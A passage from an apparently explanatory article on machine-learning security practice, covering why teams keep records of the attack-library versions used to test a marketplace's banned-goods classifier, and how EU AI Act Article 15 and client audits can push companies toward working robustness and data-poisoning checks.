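The filter hardly changed. The new version of the library produces weaker attacks, perhaps because a default setting is different. Without the old version for comparison, the team might have reported an improvement and relaxed its limit on queries.

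The same record helps with defences. If a differential privacy library turns out to add too little noise, the team can look up which filters it trained with the faulty version.

### What Article 15 adds

Requirements from outside a company can lead it to schedule a check that nobody inside has asked for. One participant told Mink and colleagues that they had taken certification courses to convince big clients that the company cared about data privacy. But no participant had learned about attacks on models from such a course.

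Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 15 probably won't cover the marketplace's classifier, because filtering banned goods isn't a listed use, but it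 would cover a model the same company used to rank job applicants.

The article gives managers at companies within its scope a legal reason to assign the work and pay for it. It doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or a limit on queries, so the team still has to choose its thresholds and explain why they are appropriate to the risk. That is much easier if the team has kept the results of its checks and a record of the tools that produced them.

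A requirement can also lead a company to produce paperwork that doesn't protect its models. The company could write a policy on data poisoning and never look at who files its reports. Clients and auditors can make this harder by asking for evidence that only a working check produces. A large retailer that sells through the marketplace could ask for the last three results of each check, the date of the latest failure, and who dealt with it.
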